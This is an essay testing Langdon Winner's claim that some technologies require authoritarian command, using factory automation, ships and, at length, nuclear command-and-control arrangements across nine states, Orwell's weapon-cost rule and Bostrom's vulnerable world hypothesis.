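If nobody can name a property of the technology that requires authority, the arrangement probably comes from the people in charge, as the union's defeat did at McCormick's factory. A working alternative is a counterexample only if it meets the standard of safety or output assumed in the claim. If a redesign would remove the need for authority, the case is one of politics by design, and people can hold whoever chose the design responsible.

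The steam engine accounted for only part of the discipline that Engels attributed to it in the cotton mill. He wrote that "the authority of the steam" fixed the workers' hours, and a single engine driving a whole mill does give everyone a reason to start together. Factories later removed that reason by fitting separate electric motors to individual machines, but the workers still had to coordinate because the cotton had to pass through its operations in order.

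Winner mentions the car assembly teams of Sweden and the worker-managed plants of Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples to Chandler, but doesn't settle the question. In 1974 Volvo opened a plant at Kalmar without the conventional moving line, which had imposed a single pace on everyone. Self-propelled carriers took each car from team to team, and the workers had some freedom to vary their pace and share out tasks. But the teams did not choose which cars to build, and Volvo's managers kept their positions. Kalmar is evidence against the claim that car assembly requires close supervision of every worker, but not against Chandler's claim about middle and top managers.

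Yugoslavia's laws went further, giving elected workers' councils formal power over their factories from 1950. The plants ran, so large-scale industry does not require private owners or managers who answer only to them. The plants still had directors, and when the Yugoslav researcher Josip Obradović studied council meetings in the 1970s, he found that managers and specialists dominated the discussion. Perhaps complicated plants favour people with technical knowledge, or perhaps these managers had other sources of influence, such as the ruling party. Critics of both experiments say that conventional plants were more productive. If they are right, sharing authority makes plants less productive, but it is still possible.

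Engels could have accepted all of this, since he had already allowed for votes and delegates. The two experiments undermine the stronger conclusion that people often draw from his essay, that complex machinery needs bosses whom the workers cannot choose or remove.

The ship is the best of the three cases for strict obedience. Its crew cannot leave and may face sudden dangers, such as storms, that no change to the ship's design can prevent. Both conditions end at the dock, where Winner says a caretaker is enough, so the need for obedience comes from the voyage rather than the ship itself. Even at sea, that need is narrower than Plato thought. *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724) describes crews who elected their captain and could vote him out, but gave him absolute command while they were fighting or chasing another ship. The danger required one person to give orders for a few hours,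 but not to hold power for the rest of the voyage or to get it from a shipowner.

### The constructivist objection

Some sociologists would reject the assumption behind these questions, that a technology has requirements for an investigator to discover. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that researchers should understand both scientific facts and technological artefacts as social constructs. Steve Woolgar complained in 1991, in a paper that Joerges quotes, that stories like the one about Moses present a technology's effect as definite when it is open to dispute. The same complaint applies to claims about what a technology requires, such as the claim, often made by managers, that the railway needs managers.

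Joerges takes up part of this view, arguing that the power of a bridge or a building lies in the rights people have over it and in who has the authority to speak for it, and hardly ever in its form. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, Joerges (1999) says he was disputing Winner's general claim about artefacts, which he doubts is true of any artefact, and was not trying to prove Winner wrong about Moses.

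*Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (Reiber, 2026) makes a more modest version of the objection. Reiber observes that the politics of technical work often appear as "technical necessity", and that deciding which constraints count as real is an ideological judgment. His example is a research programme that designs algorithms to share out goods such as housing more fairly. The programme treats self-interested behaviour and existing markets as fixed limits on any solution, although someone with different politics might want to change the housing market itself.

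Brey (2005) describes realists as holding that a technology's design can itself cause social change, in a way that does not reduce to what its makers and users do. The 2018 coach crash supports this view, because no reinterpretation of the overpass would have let the coach through. But the height of a bridge is a much simpler matter than the need for a hierarchy. Anyone who says that a railway needs managers has to decide what counts as running well and which alternatives deserve a trial, and the constructivists are right that interests and interpretation affect both decisions.

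In a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding it Empty*, Winner accused the constructivists of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice". He said they explain why one design beat its rivals but seldom ask what happened to people afterwards. He later told Joerges, "I am not interested in theories, I am interested in moral issues." His criticism of what constructivists chose to study is fair, but it doesn't answer their point about necessity, because anyone deciding whether to accept a railway's managers still needs to know whether the trains would run without them.

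Winner's 2020 preface to *The Whale and the Reactor* does not take up the argument. He repeats the bridge story, now placing the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways. He adds that the bridges can inspire a search for other examples, whatever readers think of them. He is more interested in treating artefacts as "constitutional phenomena", meaning that they help make up a political society, along with its institutions, ideals and civic habits.

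The preface also contains an example that supports his side better than the bridges do. In the fifth century BCE the Athenians built long walls connecting their city to its port at Piraeus, and the Spartans demanded that they take them down. The Spartans objected partly because the walls suggested that Athens was ready to stand apart from the other Greek cities. That interpretation was reasonable only because the walls could keep an army out.

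## Who commands nuclear weapons

Winner's claim that the atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command combines several ideas. Nuclear weapons might need tight control, so that nobody can use one without permission, even if that permission requires several people to agree. An arsenal might also need a single commander without making the rest of the country less democratic. Nine states with very different kinds of government now have nuclear weapons, so each idea can be compared with practice.

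### The always/never dilemma

American commanders at first expected to go on using atomic bombs as they became available. After the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how President Truman learned of the plan and told the commanders not to use another bomb without his explicit approval. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, a cabinet member, Truman said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

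Truman's order carried little military risk, because no other country had a bomb. After the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, presidents also had to worry about whether American weapons would survive an attack and work in time. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the resulting problem the always/never dilemma, which he explained to a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

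A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack needs them to work whenever it orders their use, even if the enemy has already destroyed much of its command system. Otherwise the enemy has a reason to strike first in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could destroy a city and start a nuclear war, so the weapons must never go off without an order. These aims conflict because many steps that make a launch more certain also make a mistaken launch more likely. If a government gives its officers in the field both the codes and the permission to use them, an enemy cannot disarm it by killing its leaders, but one confused officer could start a war.

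The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that American commands had been "asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. No organisation can guarantee that its nuclear weapons will always work when ordered, or that they will never be used by accident or without authorisation, so governments choose how much of each risk to accept. Feaver thinks the right balance changes with technology and with the threats a country faces.

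The dilemma is much milder for a warhead in storage, which nobody needs to be able to fire within minutes.

### Locks, codes and pairs of officers

Some safeguards have no effect on who holds power. US warheads contain sensors that prevent a nuclear explosion unless the weapon has gone through the spin, altitude changes and other physical conditions of an intended delivery. The sensors protect against a crew dropping a bomb by accident, and work the same way whoever gave the order.

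Coded locks take power from the people who hold a nuclear weapon and give it to whoever keeps the codes. The lock, called a permissive action link, disables a warhead until somebody enters the right code. Without one, the soldiers guarding a weapon, or an army that captured it, might be able to use it. Members of Congress pressed for the locks after finding American weapons poorly guarded at allied bases in Europe, and President Kennedy ordered their installation there in 1962.

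Other codes prove where an order came from. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) describe the American procedure in *The Finger on the Button*, which compares all nine nuclear states. The president carries a card of identification codes and reads from it to answer a challenge from an officer at the Pentagon. The Pentagon then sends the forces a message of about 150 characters, which specifies the plan and its timing and contains the codes to unlock the weapons. The challenge establishes only that the president gave the order, not that the president is sober or has understood the situation.

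The most widespread safeguard is the two-person rule, which makes certain steps impossible or illegal for anyone acting alone. Launching an American land-based missile normally takes four officers, two in each of two separate capsules, who turn their keys at the same time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without an order, and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a real one. If two officers must act together, and each behaves independently of the other, the chances become:

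- unauthorised launch: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million
- failure to carry out a real order: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50

The rule makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely but roughly doubles the chance that a real order fails. The reduction in unauthorised launches would be smaller in practice, because officers who sit together and hear the same alarms can make the same mistake.

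Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons, which political leaders hold, from the ability to use them, which belongs to crews much further down the chain of command. The American president cannot personally fire a missile, and the crew that can help fire it may not do so without an order. Because a launch requires the crew's cooperation, the crew also has some power to stop it. At least one American submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime.

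A missile officer must refuse an order that fails authentication, however senior the person giving it. In this respect, nuclear command differs from the usual picture of an authoritarian organisation, in which subordinates do whatever their superiors say. France adds a separate "security chain", which usually includes a special unit of the gendarmerie and verifies the order independently of the forces carrying it out. The officers have no say in nuclear policy, but the system depends on them to check one another as well as to obey.

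Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which superiors impose procedures so restrictive that their subordinates find ways around them, often without telling anyone. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the US Air Force had once set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Feaver concludes that the rules for handling the codes matter more than the locks, and that the people who apply the rules matter most.

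### How tight the control has to be

The United States has not always reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. From 1957 to 1968, senior commanders had advance permission to use them if an attack left no time for a presidential decision or cut off communication with the president. This permission, called predelegation, may also have extended to officers below them. From 1965 until the early 1990s, the joint US and Canadian air defence command had a narrower permission. Its commander had to keep trying to reach the civilian authorities first, and could use only low-yield defensive weapons over North American territory or waters.

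In Britain, each prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry nuclear missiles, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The options put to past prime ministers have included retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under allied command, and letting the commander make the most reasonable choice. If the prime minister chooses the last option, one naval officer may have to decide whether millions of people die. British submarines also have no coded lock that depends on a signal from London. The defence ministry considers such locks unnecessary because several crew members must act together to launch a missile.

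A 2010 Pakistani law allows the prime minister to delegate powers over nuclear weapons to two senior military officials, who may delegate them to "any employee". Russia's Perimetr system allows duty officers to order a launch if somebody has switched the system on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with the leadership has been lost.

These cases show that the decision can leave the centre, but they don't support loose control. The American commanders had permission only under stated conditions, and the letters apply only once a government has ceased to function. Political leaders set those conditions in advance, and officers need as much discipline to keep to them as to wait for an order. Letting officers decide for themselves would be riskier. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that when lower-level commanders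 can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, a conventional conflict may turn nuclear even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

Every nuclear state appears to accept this, though outsiders know little about North Korea. Democracies, one-party states and a military-dominated republic all have strict procedures against unauthorised use, as Winner predicted when he said the need did not depend on the type of regime. There are only nine cases, and the later nuclear states could study the earlier ones. Still, Winner was right that tight control is a practical necessity. None of the nine has found a way to keep a usable arsenal without a disciplined chain of command, and it is hard to think of one.

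How tightly a country must control its nuclear weapons depends partly on which weapons it chooses. China and India long kept their warheads apart from their missiles, and in India civilian agencies held the warheads. A missile crew cannot launch a warhead that somebody else is storing in another building, so these countries could rely less on codes and on the judgment of crews, but their response would be slower. A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, so both countries have had to give up this separation, or find a substitute for it, as they send nuclear-armed submarines to sea. Some of the politics of nuclear weapons therefore depends on design choices.

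### Whether one person must decide

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This rule comes mostly from policy and tradition. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the government first wrote it down in 1948, in a National Security Council paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". Official guidance reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The president can give the order from anywhere on Earth (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

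The US president may consult military advisers before ordering the use of nuclear weapons, but the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Lewis and Tertrais found conflicting accounts of whether the secretary of defense must confirm that an order came from the president, but neither the secretary nor the country's most senior military officer has a veto.

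Other countries arrange the decision differently. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais, who described the rules as of early 2019.

| State | Who can order use | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Advisers, who have no veto |
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation, and a launch may be impossible without them |
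| France | The president | The head of the president's military office reportedly enters a second code |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Two officials authenticate the order; by tradition, ministers would discuss it |
| India | A political council, with the final decision resting on the prime minister | The national security adviser may have to pass on the order |
| Pakistan | A committee of civilian and military leaders | It seeks consensus but can decide by majority vote |
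| Israel | The prime minister and at least one other authority, probably the defence minister | Possibly the military chiefs |
| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Possibly the party's top leadership |
| North Korea | The supreme leader | Unknown |

Some of the collective bodies may be less collective than they look. Xi was the only civilian on China's commission when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, and they thought the decision would probably be his alone. He has since removed several of its members. In Pakistan, the army has dominated security policy for decades. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a new commander of strategic forces. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

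Even so, Pakistan and Israel are hard to reconcile with the claim that the bomb requires a single decision-maker. Both have apparently kept usable arsenals for decades while requiring more than one person to agree to a launch. Nobody has tested either system in a nuclear war, but the same is true of the current American system. The two bombs that the United States dropped in 1945 had the formal consent of two governments. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States had promised not to use the weapon against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945.

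The usual argument for a single decision-maker is that there would be no time to consult anyone. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. After the military had detected and assessed an attack, the president might have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before the incoming ones destroyed them. Like Engels's example of the ship in danger, this argument rests on the need for speed.

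A president needs to decide within minutes only if the country plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes a delayed response in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can wait for the attack to end and still retaliate, if its communications survive and somebody is left to give the order. Feaver also favours spending money to give presidents more time, but warns against any reform that would make the arsenal unusable in a crisis.

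Some governments may be able to accept a slower decision without weakening deterrence much. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found no evidence that rivals think a country is less likely to retaliate because it requires a collective decision. They note that NATO, the Western military alliance, requires every member of its council to agree to any collective nuclear use, though the United States, Britain and France can each still act alone. The finding is modest, since governments rarely reveal how they judge an enemy's resolve.

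Relying on one person can also undermine the "always" half of the dilemma. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with his code card inside. The FBI later found the card in a bin. President Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. The United States has a line of successors in case the president cannot act, and British prime ministers can secretly name up to three deputies. Any nuclear state that prepares for its leader's death has to trust somebody else with the decision, possibly an unelected official.

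The argument from speed does not apply to a president who decides to use nuclear weapons first, because the side that strikes first chooses the moment. First use is a practical concern. In May, during the US war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) warned that President Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported on a change in American policy towards fighting a limited nuclear war.

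The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced with six colleagues, would bar spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had both confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States, its territories or its allies had taken place. This would give the two officials a new power to block a launch. If enemy missiles were in the air but had not yet landed, a lawyer could argue either way about whether there had "been a nuclear strike".

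The bill has made little progress. In July 2026 its companion in the House of Representatives was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*, and both versions will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Sixty-one per cent of Americans told pollsters that the president's sole authority made them somewhat or very uncomfortable. Critics of sole authority disagree about the remedy. Lewis and Tertrais are not convinced that Congress should share the decision. They would require the president, if time allowed, to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom would have a veto. Feaver notes that nobody has ever settled exactly how the Constitution divides decisions about war between the president and Congress.

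Having one person decide is therefore common, and it suits governments that want to be able to launch within minutes. But the bomb doesn't require it, since the United States could change its rule without redesigning any warheads. In Winner's terms, having one person decide is at most strongly compatible with the technology, and even that is doubtful for a first strike.

### Secrecy and the garrison state

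Nuclear command could also affect people who never come near a weapon. Winner suggests one way this might happen when he discusses a study of American business leaders. They had come to see the authority that worked in their companies as a model for the rest of society, and were impatient with the principle of one person, one vote. Generals and presidents might come to see nuclear command the same way, though Winner calls even the evidence about businessmen "far from conclusive".

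In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry makes the much stronger claim that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible. A conventional war needs many soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse to fight. The US Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war. Nuclear weapons allow a very few people to kill millions without the consent of those soldiers or Congress. President Nixon told a group of congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes. Scarry concludes that citizens must get rid of the weapons if they want to govern themselves.

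Scarry is right about how few people a nuclear attack needs. A launch order must pass through perhaps dozens of officers, while killing on the same scale by other means would take hundreds of thousands of people. But it is less clear that the bomb caused Congress to lose control over war in general. Congress last formally declared war in 1942, which fits her account, but presidents had sent troops to fight in the Caribbean and Central America without declarations long before the bomb existed. Congress has also struggled to control wars in which nobody used nuclear weapons. In June 2026 both houses voted, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48, to order American troops out of the war with Iran, but the resolution did not have the force of law and the war went on (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026). Scarry could reply that presidents and legislators grew used to one-person decisions because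 of the bomb, which may be true, but the timing alone is not enough to show it.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist who studied democracy, was concerned with the experts as well as the president. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that Americans had in effect accepted guardianship, meaning rule by a minority who supposedly know best, over their country's most important decisions. Plato considered guardianship the ideal and used the ship's captain as one illustration of it. Dahl replied that the decisions are moral as well as technical. An engineer may know how accurate a missile is, but that knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many foreign civilians a country should be prepared to kill, or how much risk its own citizens should bear. In his view, ordinary citizens had never had control over these decisions.

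Secrecy makes it even harder for citizens to gain control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the American nuclear programme under a civilian commission, defeating those who wanted the military to run it. But the Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Anyone who revealed it with intent to harm the United States could, in some cases, face the death penalty.

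The law has affected people with no role in the nuclear arsenal. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, and the article appeared later that year.

Some secrecy follows from the "never" half of the dilemma, since a government has good reason to hide its launch codes and the details of its warheads. Other secrets protected policies that voters might have wanted to discuss. President Eisenhower's instructions on predelegation stayed classified until after the Cold War, so for decades Americans voted without being able to read the rules under which a general could have used nuclear weapons. This history supports Dahl better than it supports Winner,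 because no property of the bomb forced the government to hide the rules for so long, and the government now openly states who can order a launch.

In 1941, before the atomic bomb existed, the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned of a possible "garrison state", in which specialists in violence would become the most powerful group in society and direct the economy towards preparation for war. The Cold War was a good test of this prediction, because the United States faced a nuclear-armed rival for four decades.

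Aaron Friedberg, a scholar of international relations, found that the prediction had failed. His *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines how the American government raised money, soldiers and weapons during the Cold War. Congress rejected a plan for universal military training, and the government ended the draft in 1973. It bought most of its weapons from private companies and never took over industrial planning. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national income during the Korean War to roughly 5 or 6 per cent in the 1980s. Friedberg attributes this to Americans' long-standing suspicion of a powerful central government and to institutions that gave opponents many chances to block its growth.

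The bomb may even have helped to prevent a garrison state. Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation partly to avoid the cost of matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier. A country that can threaten destruction with a few thousand specialists has less need to conscript and train its whole population. This same feature of nuclear weapons troubles Scarry, because relieving citizens of that burden also makes their cooperation less necessary.

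Friedberg measured the size and reach of the state, whereas Scarry and Dahl asked who controls one decision within it, so his findings don't refute their arguments. The United States could avoid militarising its economy and still leave the decision to start a nuclear war to one person. The American case also doesn't show what would happen in a country without the same suspicion of government.

In other countries, the form of government has often shaped who controls nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais found that parliamentary governments tend to make nuclear decisions more collectively, while presidential governments tend to leave them to the president. When Pakistan weakened its presidency in 2009 and 2010, it also moved the chairmanship of its nuclear command from the president to the prime minister. France is the best example of nuclear weapons shaping the form of government. In 1962 it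 adopted direct elections for its president, partly because the president could order a nuclear attack and the office seemed to need more legitimacy. Nuclear weapons thus helped to strengthen the French presidency, but through a reform that gave voters a greater role in choosing the president.

The history of the nine states thus offers little support for the idea that authoritarian command of nuclear weapons makes a country authoritarian. It does support the narrower claim that these weapons have brought lasting secrecy and, in several democracies, given one leader more power over life and death than any earlier ruler had.

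### Why knives create no such dilemma

A knife doesn't have to be ready at every moment to deter a rival from destroying the country, and a society can survive one falling into the wrong hands. In a typical year, roughly 200 to 300 people in England and Wales die in attacks with knives and other sharp instruments. At that rate, it would take about five centuries to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did. People can therefore buy kitchen knives without the kinds of controls placed on nuclear weapons, such as codes, a second person's consent or an order from the prime minister.

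## How the cost of a weapon decides who holds it

The price of a weapon can determine who holds it before anyone has to decide who commands it. A kitchen knife costs a few pounds and a rifle a few hundred, so a great many people own one. As far as anyone knows, only governments have ever had nuclear weapons.

### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a column for the British weekly *Tribune* in the autumn of 1945, Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the bomb was to make. He proposed as a general rule that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, but when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

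Orwell's evidence was a short history of firearms. Muskets could be made almost anywhere, and he thought this helped the American and French revolutions succeed. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks and bombers then reversed the trend. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected that if the bomb needed an enormous industrial effort, it would leave two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and that nobody else could resist.

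Orwell allowed for exceptions, so his rule is a claim of strong compatibility, not requirement. It also concerns who can acquire a bomb at all, whereas Winner's argument concerns what the owners must do to keep it safely. These issues were separate in Ukraine, which was left with well over a thousand long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The new state did not have to build a bomb industry to get them, but Moscow still held the launch codes, and Ukraine had sent the last of the warheads to Russia by 1996.

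Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, applies Orwell's contrast to language models, asking whether they are more like tanks or muskets. The American critic Lewis Mumford had earlier extended the contrast from weapons to technology in general. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964), which Winner quotes near the start of his own essay, describes two traditions that have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. In democratic technics, people produce things on a small scale, mostly with human skill and animal power, and the craftsman or farmer stays in charge. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BCE, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers and soldiers. Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his age.

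Mumford cares less about price than about the size of the organisation. The people in the old labour armies could disobey, and he thought automation was removing that weakness. But his scheme is broader than Orwell's rule, harder to test, and hard to use as a guide to governments. He says that democratic technics supported every historic culture until his own day, including the most oppressive, so a society full of potters and small farmers could have almost any kind of ruler. He also blames the danger on human compulsions older than the wheel, not on particular inventions.

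### What the bomb cost

The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of the American bomb at $2 billion, about as much as nine days of war. That was enough to buy roughly twenty of the United States' largest battleships. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material (enriched uranium and plutonium), and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. Fissile material is still the main expense in building a bomb.

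The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in present-day money, enough to buy 40 million rifles at $500 each. Yet once a country has the factories and the knowledge, another bomb is surprisingly cheap. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for one B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. That is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, while a kiloton's worth of electricity would cost around $50,000.

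Building a first nuclear bomb costs so much that few countries have any, but each further bomb costs little enough for those countries to build enormous stockpiles. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the worldwide peak at 70,000 warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

"Expensive" in Orwell's rule has to mean a large minimum outlay. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post on Bostrom's paper, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who used an index of theoretical lethality to compare weapons and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal per dollar. But someone with $500 can buy a rifle, while a bomb programme costs about $20 billion and can't be bought in part.

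### Poor states, armed households and cheap drones

Orwell guessed correctly that the great powers would avoid using the bomb on one another, and he was one of the first people to call the result a "cold war". He was wrong about much of the rest. He expected a self-elected oligarchy to rule each super-state, but voters in the United States, Britain and France kept removing their governments. He expected the bomb to make subject peoples' prospects even more hopeless, but France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later to a movement that had fought largely with rifles and homemade explosives. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that he also did not foresee what would happen when a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union had the largest nuclear arsenal in the world when it fell apart.

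Poor countries have also been able to afford the bomb. India was a democracy and one of the poorest countries in the world when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan's future leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1965 that his people would eat grass if they had to in order to get a bomb. Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998, when its average income was around $500 a year. It had saved time and money by using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. South Korean officials estimated in 2012 that North Korea had spent roughly $3 billion on nuclear weapons and missiles, a small fraction of what the Manhattan Project cost.

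Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have afforded the bomb but do not have one. Price explains very well why no private person owns a nuclear weapon, but it explains much less about why nine states have them and others don't. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons spreading.

Nuclear weapons made North Korea much harder for the United States to attack, but gave ordinary North Koreans no power over their rulers. Orwell misses this difference when he treats a citizen facing a government and a poor country facing a rich one as weak in the same way.

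Cheap weapons have been no more reliable a guide to who holds power. Most Iraqi households owned a gun under Saddam Hussein, who ruled for 24 years. When many Iraqis rebelled in 1991, the army defeated them with tanks and helicopters. Orwell's rule allows for this, since he said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and the rifle was not the dominant weapon in Iraq. But to apply the rule, we then need to know which weapon is dominant. Rebels with rifles beat a nuclear power in Algeria but lost to an army with helicopters in Iraq. If we can identify the dominant weapon only by looking at who won, we can't use the rule to predict the outcome.

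Small drones seem to help weaker forces against stronger ones, as the musket did. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks that cost millions, which has helped the country hold off a stronger one. In Myanmar, rebels used modified commercial drones in a successful offensive against the military government in late 2023, and the army responded by acquiring more drones and equipment to jam the rebels' drones. But Ukraine has needed more than a million drones a year, with parts that come largely from China. A weapon that people use up by the million can favour whoever has the factories, even if each one costs less than a rifle.

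### A bomb as easy to make as a kitchen tool

In all these cases cost and destructive power vary together, so it is hard to tell which one has the political effect. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment separates them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines that he had also found a way to set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physics known at the time did not rule out a shortcut of this kind.

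Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop their research without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the students it expelled would work out the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, it might try to confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

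His argument depends on the number of people who would use such a bomb. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. Suppose that exactly one person in a million succeeds, and that each attack kills as many people as the Hiroshima bomb:

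share of population killed = share who attack × deaths per attack = 0.000001 × 140,000 = 0.14

That is 14 per cent, just under the threshold. If the same people each killed one person with a knife, they would kill one person in a million. The calculation is crude, because attackers would often choose the same cities and survivors would leave them, but it shows how little malice a society could tolerate once the weapon was cheap and powerful.

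| | Limited destructive power | Enormous destructive power |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | **Knife.** Almost anyone can own one, and police and courts can deal with most misuse afterwards. | **Easy bomb.** The government must stop nearly every attack in advance, or it may lose its cities and then its authority. |
| **Costly** | **Battleship.** Only a state can afford one, which favours governments over rebels and rich countries over poor ones. | **Actual bomb.** Few states have one. Each must control it tightly, and the owners have reason to keep others out. |

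A state can survive losing control of a battleship. In 1905 the crew of the Russian battleship *Potemkin* mutinied, fired a few shells at Odessa and surrendered in Romania after eleven days. A nuclear-armed submarine is also very expensive, but losing control of one could be far worse. The need for strict command therefore comes mainly from a weapon's destructive power, while its cost determines how many people a government has to control. For existing nuclear weapons, that is a few thousand officers and technicians, but it would be everyone if a bomb were cheap and easy to make.

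Orwell had considered the same possibility in 1945. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have plunged the world into barbarism, or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Bostrom's version suggests people would need a police state to survive such a bomb. Cheap weapons give ordinary people a chance only if a society can withstand the damage its worst members do with them.

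The pressure also depends on how easy the weapon is to make. If five people with some skill needed a year to make a bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now.

### Would safety require watching everyone?

Bostrom argues that if anybody could make such a weapon, states would need to monitor people closely enough to catch anyone who started making one. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. States would also need some form of global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could shelter attackers.

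Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he does not judge overall whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks the proposal. One reader of the essay defended Bostrom, arguing that critics often miss how conditional his claim is.

Hanson doubts that the condition is getting closer. He had seen no data showing that small groups grow more destructive over time, and he worries that extreme cases make bad law. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that an individual working alone cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. That claim is hard to accept after 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Hanson's point about the data is better, but a flat trend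 is weak evidence about whether a future invention will break it.

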